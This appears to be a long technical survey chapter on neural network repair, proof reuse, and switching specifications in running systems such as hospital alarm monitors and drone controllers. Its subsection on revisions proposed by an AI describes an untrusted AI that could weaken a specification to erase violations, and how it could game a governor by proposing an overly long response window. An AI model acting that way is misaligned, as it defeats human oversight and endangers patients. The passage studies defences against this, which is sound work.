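Reuse works best when the change is small and the original search was long. If a fresh proof takes two seconds, loading and checking old results may take longer. A new network layout makes a saved tree meaningless, because the ReLUs it refers to may no longer exist. Retraining the same layout from random weights is nearly as bad. The old splits are still safe to use, but each ReLU may now respond to something completely different, so splitting on the same ones first may not help.

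A tree can also deteriorate over many revisions. Each reuse may add splits, and earlier splits may no longer be needed. Wei and Liu divide the inputs again when the old division makes the bounds noticeably looser.

If someone finds a bug in the verifier, the team should discard any learned conflicts and templates the faulty version produced, because a single false conflict can make every later proof wrong. The team can keep the saved trees if a corrected verifier recomputes all the bounds. A certificate for a new result is incomplete if it relies on inherited conflicts that have no certificates of their own.

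When none of these reasons applies, a team can use a rough calculation to decide whether to try reuse first. Suppose a fresh proof takes t minutes, and trying reuse takes r minutes and succeeds with probability p. If reuse fails, the team still has to run the fresh proof. The expected total time is r + (1 - p)t, which is less than t when r is less than p·t. With a 60% chance of success and a fresh proof that takes ten hours, reuse is worth trying first if the attempt takes less than six hours. A team with spare machines can run both at once and take whichever verdict comes first.

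## Repairing a network that fails the new specification

Suppose a team lowers the output limit for the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) to 1.5, with both inputs still between -1 and 1. The counterexample found earlier, (1, 0) with y = 2, violates this limit, so reusing old proofs won't help. The team has to repair the network, which means changing it so that it provably meets the specification, ideally while preserving the behavior that was already good.

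The output is y = a1·h1 + a2·h2, where h1 and h2 are the ReLU outputs and both weights start at 1. At (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so y = 2·a1 and a1 can be at most 0.75. At (1, -1), y = 2·a2, so a2 has the same limit. These limits are enough, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. Lowering both weights from 1 to 0.75 is therefore the smallest change to the output weights that works.

The repair reduces every non-zero output by a quarter, which changes the network's behaviour on three-quarters of the input square, including at inputs that already met the specification. For example, the input (0.5, 0) gave y = 1 before the repair and now gives 0.75.

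The team could instead add a ReLU so that the network outputs y - ReLU(y - 1.5), the smaller of y and 1.5. This cap also satisfies the specification and changes the output on only about 14% of the square. Practical repair methods likewise either change existing weights or add a correction.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The most familiar remedy is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train further. Suppose training adjusts the two output weights and the two weights on x1 until y is 1.5 at (1, 0), which lowers all four weights to about 0.87. At (1, 1), y is still about 1.62, so the network fails near the known counterexample even though it passes at that point. The team can verify again and train on the new counterexample, but this loop is not guaranteed to end.

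Some researchers use "repair" for methods that aim only to reduce failures. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) counts a repair as successful if the measured rate of violations falls below a threshold and accuracy drops by no more than a set tolerance. That is a reasonable goal for an image classifier with many small faults, but meeting it doesn't prove that the network satisfies the new specification.

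### The smallest change to the weights

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) turned repair into a verification query. The query fixes the faulty inputs and searches for changes to the weights of one layer, whereas an ordinary query searches for an input with the weights fixed. For the small network, the verifier would check whether changing each output weight by at most δ can bring y down to 1.5 at (1, 0). Repeating the query with different values of δ finds the smallest one that works, 0.25.

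The method allows changes to only one layer because changing two would multiply unknowns together. If that layer is the output layer and the size of a repair is its largest single weight change, the problem is a linear program.

A solution is guaranteed to work only at the listed inputs. If the size of a repair is instead the sum of all weight changes, the solver could satisfy the limit at (1, 0) by lowering a1 to 0.5 and leaving a2 at 1, but the output at (1, -1) would still be 2. Goldberger and colleagues therefore verify each repaired network, add any new counterexample to the list, and solve again. If the loop ends, the result is the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the whole specification.

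On an ACAS Xu network, the researchers stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. Each of the three repairs had changed one or two weights by a few thousandths.

They also found that minimal changes to a network's weights can greatly change its behaviour. They trained a digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons to give odd labels to 100 secret images, which would let its owner recognise a stolen copy. They then looked for the smallest changes to the output layer that would remove these watermarks. Removing one watermark cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87% on average, removing five cut it to 59%, and removing all 100 cut it to 5%.

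### Provable repair over whole regions

Changing a hidden weight is difficult to analyse because the weight affects both when a ReLU switches phase and what it outputs when active. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these roles by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy is the original network and determines the phases, while the second computes the values. The repair changes only the second copy, so every phase stays fixed and the output depends linearly on changes to any one layer. A linear program then either finds the smallest repair of that layer or proves that none exists.

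The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The two ReLUs of the small network switch phase along lines that cut the square into four triangles, with five corners in total. The output is linear on each triangle, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Only two corners, (1, 1) and (1, -1), are above the limit, so a repair that brings y down to 1.5 at both works for the whole square.

A drawback of the separation is that the repaired function can be discontinuous. Suppose the repair lowers the first ReLU's weight on x1 to 0.5 in the value copy. At (0.5, -0.5), where the original x1 + x2 is 0, the unit's output jumps from 0 on the inactive side to -0.25 on the active side.

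Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that had classified only 18.6% of a set of 752 images correctly. Their best repair took eight and a half minutes and corrected every error, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Further training also corrected every error, but took over an hour and lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

The ACAS Xu repair enforced property 8 on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, because the method for finding the corners didn't scale beyond two dimensions on such a network. The repair took 21 seconds. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices, but the other 290 remained, so the property is proved only on the slices. The repair damaged none of 5,466 inputs that had been correct, whereas further training broke 650 of them.

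### Adding a correcting component

The cap works for the small network because its specification sets the same limit for every input. Most specifications apply only in certain regions, so a correction has to switch on in those regions and off elsewhere. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, a method that builds such a correction for each faulty linear region. A linear region is a set of inputs on which each ReLU either stays active or stays inactive.

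In the small network, one such region is the triangle where both ReLUs are active and y = 2·x1. Subtracting x1/2 there brings the maximum down to 1.5. To confine this correction, REASSURE adds a small network g that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch is

ReLU(-x1/2 + g/2 - 1/2) - ReLU(x1/2 + g/2 - 1/2)

When g is 1, this equals -x1/2. When g is 0, both terms are 0 for every allowed x1. Because g cannot drop from 1 to 0 instantly, the patch slightly changes outputs along the edge. Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, every neighbouring region that met the specification still meets it.

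Patches for adjoining regions can overlap. The neighbouring triangle, where only the first ReLU is active, also needs a correction of -0.5 at (1, 1). Adding both patches at that point would lower y to 1 instead of 1.5. REASSURE therefore applies the first patch to both regions, then adds only the difference between the two corrections in the second region.

Fu and Li removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' classifier with no measurable loss of accuracy. They also repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified collision-avoidance network in 2.5 seconds, with accuracy falling from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method reduced accuracy to 85.6%. But each of Fu and Li's patches added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that started with roughly 3,000.

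Very local repairs can leave much of a fault in place when the counterexamples are only some of its effects. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier using 100 images with varying amounts of fog. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 5.9 points. A patch confined to the faulty regions would probably have helped much less with new foggy images. Patches suit a revision that changes the desired behavior in a narrow set of situations.

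| Option | What it guarantees | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | Nothing until a verifier checks the result | Any output |
| Smallest weight change at listed inputs | Correct outputs at those inputs and a minimal change to one layer | Any other output |
| Provable repair over regions | Correct outputs throughout the regions, or a proof that the chosen layer has no repair | Outputs elsewhere, and continuity |
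| Correcting patches | Correct outputs in the patched regions and no change away from them | Outputs just outside the regions; the network also grows |

### Why repair is harder than verification

Verification checks whether all inputs satisfy a specification for given weights, while repair involves determining whether any weights would make this true. Verification is the special case of repair in which the team may change no weights, so repair in general is at least as hard.

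Wurm proves that repair with freely adjustable weights is in ∃∀ℝ, the second level of the real hierarchy. This class contains questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" The conditions are polynomial for the same reason as with uncertain weights. If each weight must come from a finite list, Wurm shows that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of the backdoor search described earlier. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is complete for these classes.

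The linear programs above are faster because they solve a narrower problem. They change one layer and need a finite list of points, which can be enormous when the points are the corners of a region.

Wurm also warns that rounding can undo a repair. If the small network's hardware stores weights to one decimal place, the repaired weight 0.75 may become 0.8. The output at (1, 1) is then 1.6, and the network fails the specification again. The solver should therefore search only among weights that the hardware can store, or the team should verify the network after rounding.

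### Repairing a controller

For a system that acts over time, the repair may need to change an action well before the violation. The braking car described earlier needs 6.25 metres to stop when it closes on an obstacle at 10 metres per second. If the gap is 5 metres, no action will prevent a collision, so the repair has to make the car brake earlier.

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, searches backwards for that earlier action. When reachability analysis finds states that could lead to danger, ReachECO tries other actions and looks for one with a safe continuation. If there is none, it goes back a step and requires a safe continuation that is one step longer. It also records the states from which it found no escape, so that later searches avoid them.

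Each successful search gives a list of permitted actions for certain cells of the state space. A solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all the lists and stays close to the original controller. The result becomes a small circuit that corrects the controller's output only in those cells.

ReachECO always terminates, and any controller it returns has a safety certificate. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one exists under its over-estimates of the reachable states.

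In cruise control, ReachECO repaired and certified all five controllers. Given a list of the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the actions. Without the list, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Fine-tuning the same controllers with the list took 25 seconds and changed 97%. For spacecraft docking, one controller needed no changes, another needed changes in 5 cells, and the third in 3,309, which is less than 0.001% of its cells. The car controller that had passed 1,000 simulated runs but failed certification needed changes in 39 cells, which ReachECO found in 42 seconds.

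These systems have few state variables, and the exact patches depend on an unusual type of controller. Kresse and colleagues also tried REASSURE on an ordinary ReLU controller. The repair changed only 1.2% of the actions, but they could not certify the result because their verifier didn't support the patched architecture. A team should check that its verifier supports the patched network before choosing a repair method.

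Runtime violations can guide a repair even without a model of the environment. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, trained a controller together with a barrier certificate and monitored both. The monitor flags states where the system is unsafe or a condition of the certificate fails, and these states become new training data. A failed condition can give warning before any collision.

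The researchers tested their method on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Retraining on flagged states raised the share of time the drone stayed safe from 94.0% to 99.1%, while retraining only on actual collisions raised it to 96.6%. The certificate's condition on how its value changes over time held 45% of the time before the repair and about 91% afterwards. A barrier certificate has to meet its conditions everywhere, so this one does not prove the drone safe, and the researchers state that their method does not guarantee correctness.

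### When one repair undoes another

Suppose the first repair lowers the small network's output weights to 0.75, and a second revision then requires y to be at least 0.9 at (0.5, 0). The repaired network returns 0.75 there. Raising both weights to 0.9 fixes this, but y is then 1.8 at (1, 1), which violates the first revision again. Fu and Li call this circular repair. When they tried Sotoudeh and Thakur's method in a collision-avoidance test, repairing 20 or 50 faulty regions broke 8% of the previously correct regions they checked.

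The remedy is to require each new repair to satisfy every specification still in force, but this makes repairs harder to find. With 400 images, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair their image classifier in any of its ten adjustable layers. With 752 images, two layers provably had no repair, and the search for a repair in a third timed out.

ReachECO also keeps the constraints from earlier repairs. If two of them require different actions in the same cell, it searches for an earlier point to intervene. Verification work also grows, because a change to shared weights requires new proofs of all the earlier specifications, although the reuse methods in the previous section can speed these up. After a local patch, a proof about a single pass through the network remains valid if its input set doesn't intersect the altered region.

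*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of revisions in which five new obstacles appear one after another. The method draws a box around each obstacle and keeps the old controller and barrier certificate outside it. Inside the box, it builds a new certificate by using a linear program to change only the last layer of an earlier one. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. It then checks that no run can become unsafe by crossing between the areas covered by the two certificates.

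On one benchmark, repairing the controllers took 68 seconds for the first obstacle and about 14 seconds for each of the next two. Retraining everything took 1,516 seconds for the first obstacle and failed within two hours for the second. The savings varied, and repair for the first obstacle in a pendulum task took over 15 minutes. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

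With a box 60% of the default size, the method failed on both benchmarks in the main comparison, and at 140% it had to retrain. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

### Recognising specifications that no repair can satisfy

A repair can fail because the specifications conflict or because the method is too limited. In the last example, the first revision limits each output weight to 0.75, so their sum is at most 1.5, but the second requires a sum of at least 1.8, so no choice of output weights can satisfy both. The specifications are still compatible, because the original network with the cap returns 1 at (0.5, 0) and never exceeds 1.5.

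A team can look for real conflicts between rules without using the network. For each group of rules that apply to a common input, a solver checks whether any output satisfies them all. For example, no output satisfies both "y is at most 1.5 everywhere" and "y is at least 1.6 when x1 exceeds 0.9" when x1 is above 0.9. Checking only pairs can miss conflicts, because rules that require score A to be below B, B below C, and C below A are compatible in pairs but impossible together.

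Rules about different inputs can also conflict. Suppose y must be at most 0.5 when x1 is at most 0, and at least 1 when x1 is above 0. Each input has an acceptable output, but a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0.5 to 1, so the team has to leave a gap between the two regions. If another rule limits the change in output to twice the change in input, the gap must be at least 0.25 wide.

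Whether a controller can be repaired also depends on the environment model. If the specification allows the car above to start 5 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second, no controller can satisfy it. The team must then exclude that starting state or improve the brakes. When ReachECO finds no repair even at the first step, the specification may be impossible to satisfy, or ReachECO's over-estimates of the reachable states may be too wide.

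If the rules pass these checks, the team can try another layer, a patch or a larger network. It can also redesign and retrain the system, as the researchers did with the spacecraft controller described earlier. If the rules conflict, a solver can find a smallest group of rules that cannot all be satisfied, and people have to decide which of them to relax.

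## Changing the specification while the system runs

A hospital requires a nurse to answer every alarm within five minutes, and a runtime monitor checks that this happens. An alarm sounds at minute 0. At minute 3 the hospital raises the limit to eight minutes, and at minute 6 a nurse answers. The answer is a minute late under the old rule but in time under the new one, so a monitor that always applies the current rule would report no violation.

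Lowering the limit causes the opposite problem. If the hospital cut it to two minutes at minute 3, the same monitor would immediately report a violation that nobody could have prevented.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, avoids both problems by tying each obligation to the version of the specification under which it arose. In the original example, the monitor would record these deadlines:

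| Alarm sounds at minute | Version in force | Answer due by minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (five minutes) | 5 |
| 2 | 1 (five minutes) | 7 |
| 4 | 2 (eight minutes) | 12 |

The monitor needs version 1 until minute 8 at the latest, when the last alarm under that version falls due. Without a record of which version applies to each alarm, the verdict depends on when somebody installs the revision, and an administrator could prevent the monitor from reporting a violation by raising the limit at minute 4.

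Sometimes a team wants a stricter rule to cover alarms that are already open, for example after discovering that a drug pump is faulty. It can add a separate obligation when the rule changes, such as answering every open alarm within one minute. This leaves verdicts under the old rule unchanged.

### Keeping partial results

The easiest way to change a monitor is to restart it with the new rule, but this loses what it has already observed. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) shows how to avoid this for a network of body sensors. In each measurement cycle, a central unit requests data, the thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor must reply within two seconds after that. The monitor is a small automaton whose state records which step the cycle has reached.

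Suppose the thermometer has replied and the team adds a glucose sensor to the end of the chain. A restarted monitor would wait for the next cycle to begin, leaving the current one unchecked. Carwehl and colleagues' method instead adds a state for the glucose sensor and keeps the monitor in its current state, waiting for the pulse sensor. If the team removes a sensor while the monitor is waiting for it, the monitor moves on to the next sensor in the chain.

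The change goes into the same queue as the sensor events, so the monitor processes all earlier events under the old rule and never changes halfway through a step. On a small Arduino board, a change took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 for replacing the monitor.

The monitor classified all 180 test runs correctly, but the rules did not change during those runs. Carwehl and colleagues had no reference verdicts for what should happen after a change. When a deadline changes, their method also updates timers that are already running, which can cause an immediate violation. With this method, a team can still judge old alarms by the old rule if it stores a fixed deadline with each open alarm.

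### Handing over control

Unlike a monitor, which only observes, a controller has to keep acting while its specification changes. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a temporal specification. The controller satisfies the specification for any environment behavior that meets the stated assumptions. Dynamic controller update extends reactive synthesis to replacing a controller that is already running.

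Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, apply it to drones that receive a new mission in flight. The synthesis program constructs a new controller and a function that translates the old controller's current state into a starting state for the new one. Because the drone keeps flying during synthesis, the result has to work wherever the drone is when the swap happens. It must meet four conditions:

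- The old safety rules hold until the controller signals `stopOld`.
- The new specification holds from the moment the controller signals `startNew`.
- A transition requirement, written by the user, holds throughout.
- After the swap, the controller eventually gives both signals and makes any necessary changes to the drone's software.

The usual transition requirement is that at least one of the two specifications always applies:

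G(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

A controller may have to delay the switch to a new specification. In one example, a delivery drone is carrying two packages when the new controller takes over, and the new mission forbids carrying three at once. If the controller followed the new mission immediately, the drone would end up carrying a third package, so the controller first delivers the two under the old rules.

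Sometimes the usual requirement cannot be met, however long the switch is delayed. For example, if the old mission bans a drone from the right side of an area and the new one bans it from the left, the drone breaks one of the rules wherever it is. If the user drops the requirement without replacing it, the controller may do anything between `stopOld` and `startNew`. Zudaire and colleagues replace it with a rule for that interval, which keeps the drone in the two cells at the bottom of the map until the new mission starts.

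In this approach, the old mission's outstanding deliveries lapse when the new controller takes over, unless the transition requirement preserves them. In *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021), by contrast, the new controller must meet every obligation the old one left open, but the old specification creates no new obligations after the switch.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a satellite that sends instructions to research stations on Mars. When one station breaks, engineers could remove it from the specification and restart the satellite with a new controller. But another station may still be waiting for an instruction that the old controller was supposed to send, and it could then wait forever. Carrying unfinished obligations over to the new controller is the safer default for alarms and requests, although a drone sometimes has to abandon a delivery. Finkbeiner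 and colleagues prove that synthesis with inherited obligations is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis, 2EXPTIME, where the time needed can grow doubly exponentially. Zudaire and colleagues restrict the form of the mission so that synthesis takes polynomial time.

These methods construct the controller themselves. For a learned controller, engineers can use a shield, a verified program that replaces an action when it could lead to danger. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies shields for a robot whose safety specification keeps changing because it discovers obstacles as it moves. Covering every combination of 20 possible obstacles would take about a million shields, so the researchers prepare one per obstacle and combine the relevant ones during operation.

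The combined shield allows only actions that every relevant shield allows. This can leave some states with no allowed action, so the program removes those states, along with any action that could lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has an allowed action. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and computing a shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

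The robot must not switch to a shield that doesn't cover its current state, so Corsi and colleagues have it keep the old shield until a new one does. To make this safe, each shield treats everything the robot can't yet see as an obstacle, so the robot can stay within its visible surroundings for as long as necessary. Their proof applies only to stationary obstacles.

### Revisions proposed by an AI

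An AI that watches a system could also propose changes to the system's specification. But if it can install them itself, it can remove violations by weakening the specification. Lanotte has an untrusted AI propose changes and a conventional program, called the governor, decide whether to adopt them.

The specifications in this scheme have the form "after a trigger, a response follows within a time window in at least a given share of cases". Trigger and response each have a protected part and an adaptive part:

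- trigger = protected trigger or adaptive trigger
- response = protected response and adaptive response

For hospital alarms, the protected trigger could be the critical alarms, and the protected response could be a documented intervention. No revision can then exclude critical alarms, because of the "or", and none can accept a response without an intervention, because of the "and". A revision may change one adaptive part and may choose a success threshold and time window from a list the designer fixed in advance.

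The governor works as follows:

1. When the success rate under the current version drops, it asks the AI for proposals.
2. It discards proposals that break the rules above and selects one of the rest.
3. It tests the selected candidate on cases that arise after the selection, while the current version stays in force.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate applies from the next event onwards. Open obligations keep their old version.

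Testing the proposal requires fresh cases because the AI chose it using the old ones. If the AI picks the best of eight candidates on past data, the winner will probably perform better on that data than on new cases.

From q fresh cases with an observed success rate p̂, the governor computes a cautious lower limit on the candidate's success rate:

L = p̂ - √(ln(π²q²/(6δ)) / (2q))

δ is the permitted probability of error. The limit holds for all values of q at once, so the governor can check it after every case without raising the risk of a mistake. Each revision gets half the error budget of the one before. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, no matter how many revisions follow or how bad the AI's proposals are.

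### When a high success rate hides a failure

Suppose a ward has 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are critical. Nurses answer all 9,900 ordinary alarms in time and none of the critical ones, so the overall success rate is 99%. With δ = 0.0125, half of the first revision's budget, the lower limit is about 95.6%, above a required 90%. A governor that checked only this figure would adopt the revision. Preserving the protected trigger doesn't help, because the critical alarms are still counted but are too few to bring the limit below 90%.

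Lanotte therefore requires the protected cases to pass a separate test, which uses the other half of the budget. Here the success rate on those cases and its lower limit are both 0, so the governor rejects the revision.

This protection requires a lot of data. For a threshold of 90%, the governor needs at least 928 protected cases, even if every one succeeds. If 1% of alarms are critical, collecting them takes about 92,800 alarms on average, or ten months on a ward with 300 a day. A candidate that never passes also blocks further revisions, because the scheme allows one attempt per version.

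Lanotte tested the scheme in simulations with a required success rate of 90% for protected cases. The table shows how many runs adopted a revision.

| Simulated situation | Overall test only | Overall and protected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases protected, none succeed | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 20% protected, 88% of them succeed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 20% protected, 92% succeed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
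| 20% protected, 95% succeed | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The revision was acceptable, with a protected success rate of 92%, but the simulation ended before the governor had collected enough evidence. In a longer experiment with repeated revisions, the protected success rate fell in stages from 99% to 55%. With the overall test alone, 27 of 100 runs adopted a revision while that rate was below 90%, but no runs did so with both tests.

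Another simulation had 30,000 hospital alarms, about a tenth of them critical. The AI proposed moving the end of the response window from 3 to 8 time units. The revised rule succeeded for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The overall test accepted it after 3,321 cases, while the combined test never did. The governor also rejected a proposal to remove the protected response, without needing any data.

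All the data were synthetic, and the AI was a small statistical model that ranked candidates by their predicted overall success. It never received the success rate for protected cases, so it caused these failures by optimising what it could measure. The experiments don't show how the governor would perform against a more capable AI that searched for weaknesses in it.

One such weakness is the time window. The designer's list limits it, but the protected parts do not, and the governor tests critical alarms against whatever window the AI proposes. If the list allowed an hour, the AI could propose that, and almost every alarm would pass both tests. For critical alarms, the longest window on the list should therefore be one that clinicians would accept even if the AI always chose it.

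The guarantee also covers only the cases used as evidence, not alarms after the switch. If the hospital cuts its night staff the next day, the success rate may fall sharply even though the test was correct. Any claim about future alarms requires assuming that conditions stay similar. Lanotte points out that no amount of earlier data can establish this, because two processes can produce identical data up to the switch and differ afterwards. A team should therefore keep measuring both success rates after adopting a revision.

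### Correcting a rule or excusing a failure

When a system can't meet a time limit, engineers may want to know the tightest limit it can meet. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes this automatically. A model checker searches for a run that violates the specification. If it finds one, the method relaxes the limit just enough to allow that run, and the search starts again.

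Suppose a model of the ward allows answers up to seven minutes after an alarm. With a limit of five minutes, the model checker might find a run in which the answer comes after six, so the program raises the limit to six. The next counterexample has an answer after seven minutes, so the program raises the limit to seven, and the search finds no more counterexamples. Andrew and colleagues prove that the method never relaxes a limit more than necessary.

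The researchers tried the program on a model of a robot that leaves its base to look for food and should return within three time units. The program found that no time limit would work, because the modelled robot had no battery and could search forever. After they added a battery and a rule to return when it runs low, the program found a limit of 20.

The method needs a model of the system, and the user must choose which time limit to relax and how long the search's runs should be. If the runs are too short, the search can miss slow cases. Andrew and colleagues intend it for the design phase, where it could apply to 124 of the 419 requirements they collected from eight projects. A team could use it to prepare a weaker specification for each foreseeable fault, such as when a lift runs on its backup motor and needs 60 seconds instead of 30.

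But a limit that the system can meet isn't necessarily acceptable. One of the 419 requirements is a regulation that a lung ventilator must keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a degraded ventilator lasts only 90 minutes, the program can produce a specification with 90, and the ventilator will satisfy it, but the patient's needs haven't changed. The 90-minute figure shows how severe the fault is and may help staff plan around it, but making it the requirement would excuse the ventilator's failure to meet the regulation.

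A specification can contain false assumptions about the system's environment. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies specifications that separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. In the paper's example, a controller decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. The controller must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the connection.

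The specification assumes that nobody locks the controller. When somebody does, the guarantees no longer apply. An earlier repair method dropped this assumption, but it also dropped the guarantee that a locked controller grants nothing. Georgescu and colleagues found that a more realistic assumption, that every lock eventually ends, is enough to keep all the guarantees.

Performance data can't show whether a change to the specification corrects a mistake in it or merely excuses violations. Raising the alarm limit from five minutes to eight removes the same violations whether clinicians have found that eight minutes is safe or the ward is short of nurses. The justification has to come from evidence about what patients need. A good test is whether the people responsible would have accepted the new limit before they saw the violations. If they wouldn't have, but the system has to keep running,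 they can grant an exception with an end date and keep counting violations of the original limit.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a controlled system never enters an unsafe state. Revising the specification to add unsafe states can invalidate the certificate, and verifying a new one over the whole state space may take hours. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check a neural certificate only for states that the system could reach soon.

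At each step, the monitor reads the current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. This requires a model of the system and limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller itself. If the region contains no unsafe states, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it examines the boundary of the set that the certificate declares safe. On each piece of this boundary, every ReLU in the certificate is either active throughout or inactive throughout, so the certificate's conditions become linear and quick to check. If a condition fails on a piece inside the region, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

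Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another. The monitor looked up to 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. Verifying the certificates in advance took 50 seconds for a small network and 253 seconds for a larger one. Verification for a third network had not finished after two hours.

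The monitor finds more problems with a longer horizon. For a certificate known to be faulty, it gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. The other runs stayed away from the faulty parts, so even a faulty certificate can be good enough for a particular run.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof in advance, which covers every run for all time, because the monitor covers only the current run for the next few seconds. A warning may come when the system is already too close to danger for the fail-safe to work. To give h seconds of warning, the monitor has to look ahead by h plus two control intervals. Every check also has to finish within one interval, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish.

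The method could still be useful after a revision, because engineers can give the monitor the new unsafe states immediately and fully verify the certificate while the monitor runs. Henzinger and colleagues did not test the method with changing specifications.

### A procedure for switching versions

The following procedure combines these methods for a system that has to keep running.

1. **State the reason.** The person responsible for the requirement, such as a senior clinician for hospital alarms, records whether the change is a correction or a temporary exception. This person also decides which cases are protected and which limits no revision may exceed, before seeing any proposal.
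2. **Check the new version.** Engineers work out which earlier proofs still apply and verify the rest.
3. **Specify the transition.** The team writes down which rules apply between the two versions, what happens to open obligations, and how long the change may take.
4. **Run both versions in parallel.** The old version stays in force while the new one is tested on fresh cases, with separate results for the protected ones.
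5. **Approve.** The person responsible for the requirement approves its new meaning, and an engineer who didn't write the revision approves the evidence. An AI may prepare the proposal and the evidence but approves neither.
6. **Switch at a safe point.** The change takes effect between two events, and only when the system is in a state that the new version covers. Until then, the old version continues.
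7. **Close the old version.** It remains available until its last obligation ends, and the log records the version that applies to each obligation.
8. **Watch for problems.** The team decides before the switch which results will trigger a rollback, and approves that rollback in advance so that the operator on duty can start it without asking anyone.

A rollback is also a change of version and needs the same care. Alarms that sounded under version 2 keep its eight-minute limit after the hospital returns to version 1. A physical system may be unable to meet the old specification immediately. In the no-fly example, the old rules forbid the drone from being on the right side, so if it has already crossed, the team also needs a transition requirement for the return flight.

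If the team replaced version 1 because it was dangerous, a rollback should switch to a simple fallback rather than to version 1, such as landing the drone or having a nurse check every patient in person. Zudaire and colleagues' drone system includes a fallback controller, which takes over when an event occurs that the current controller can't handle. Returning from the fallback to version 2 should require the same approvals as the original switch, because the evidence for version 2 has just proved inadequate.
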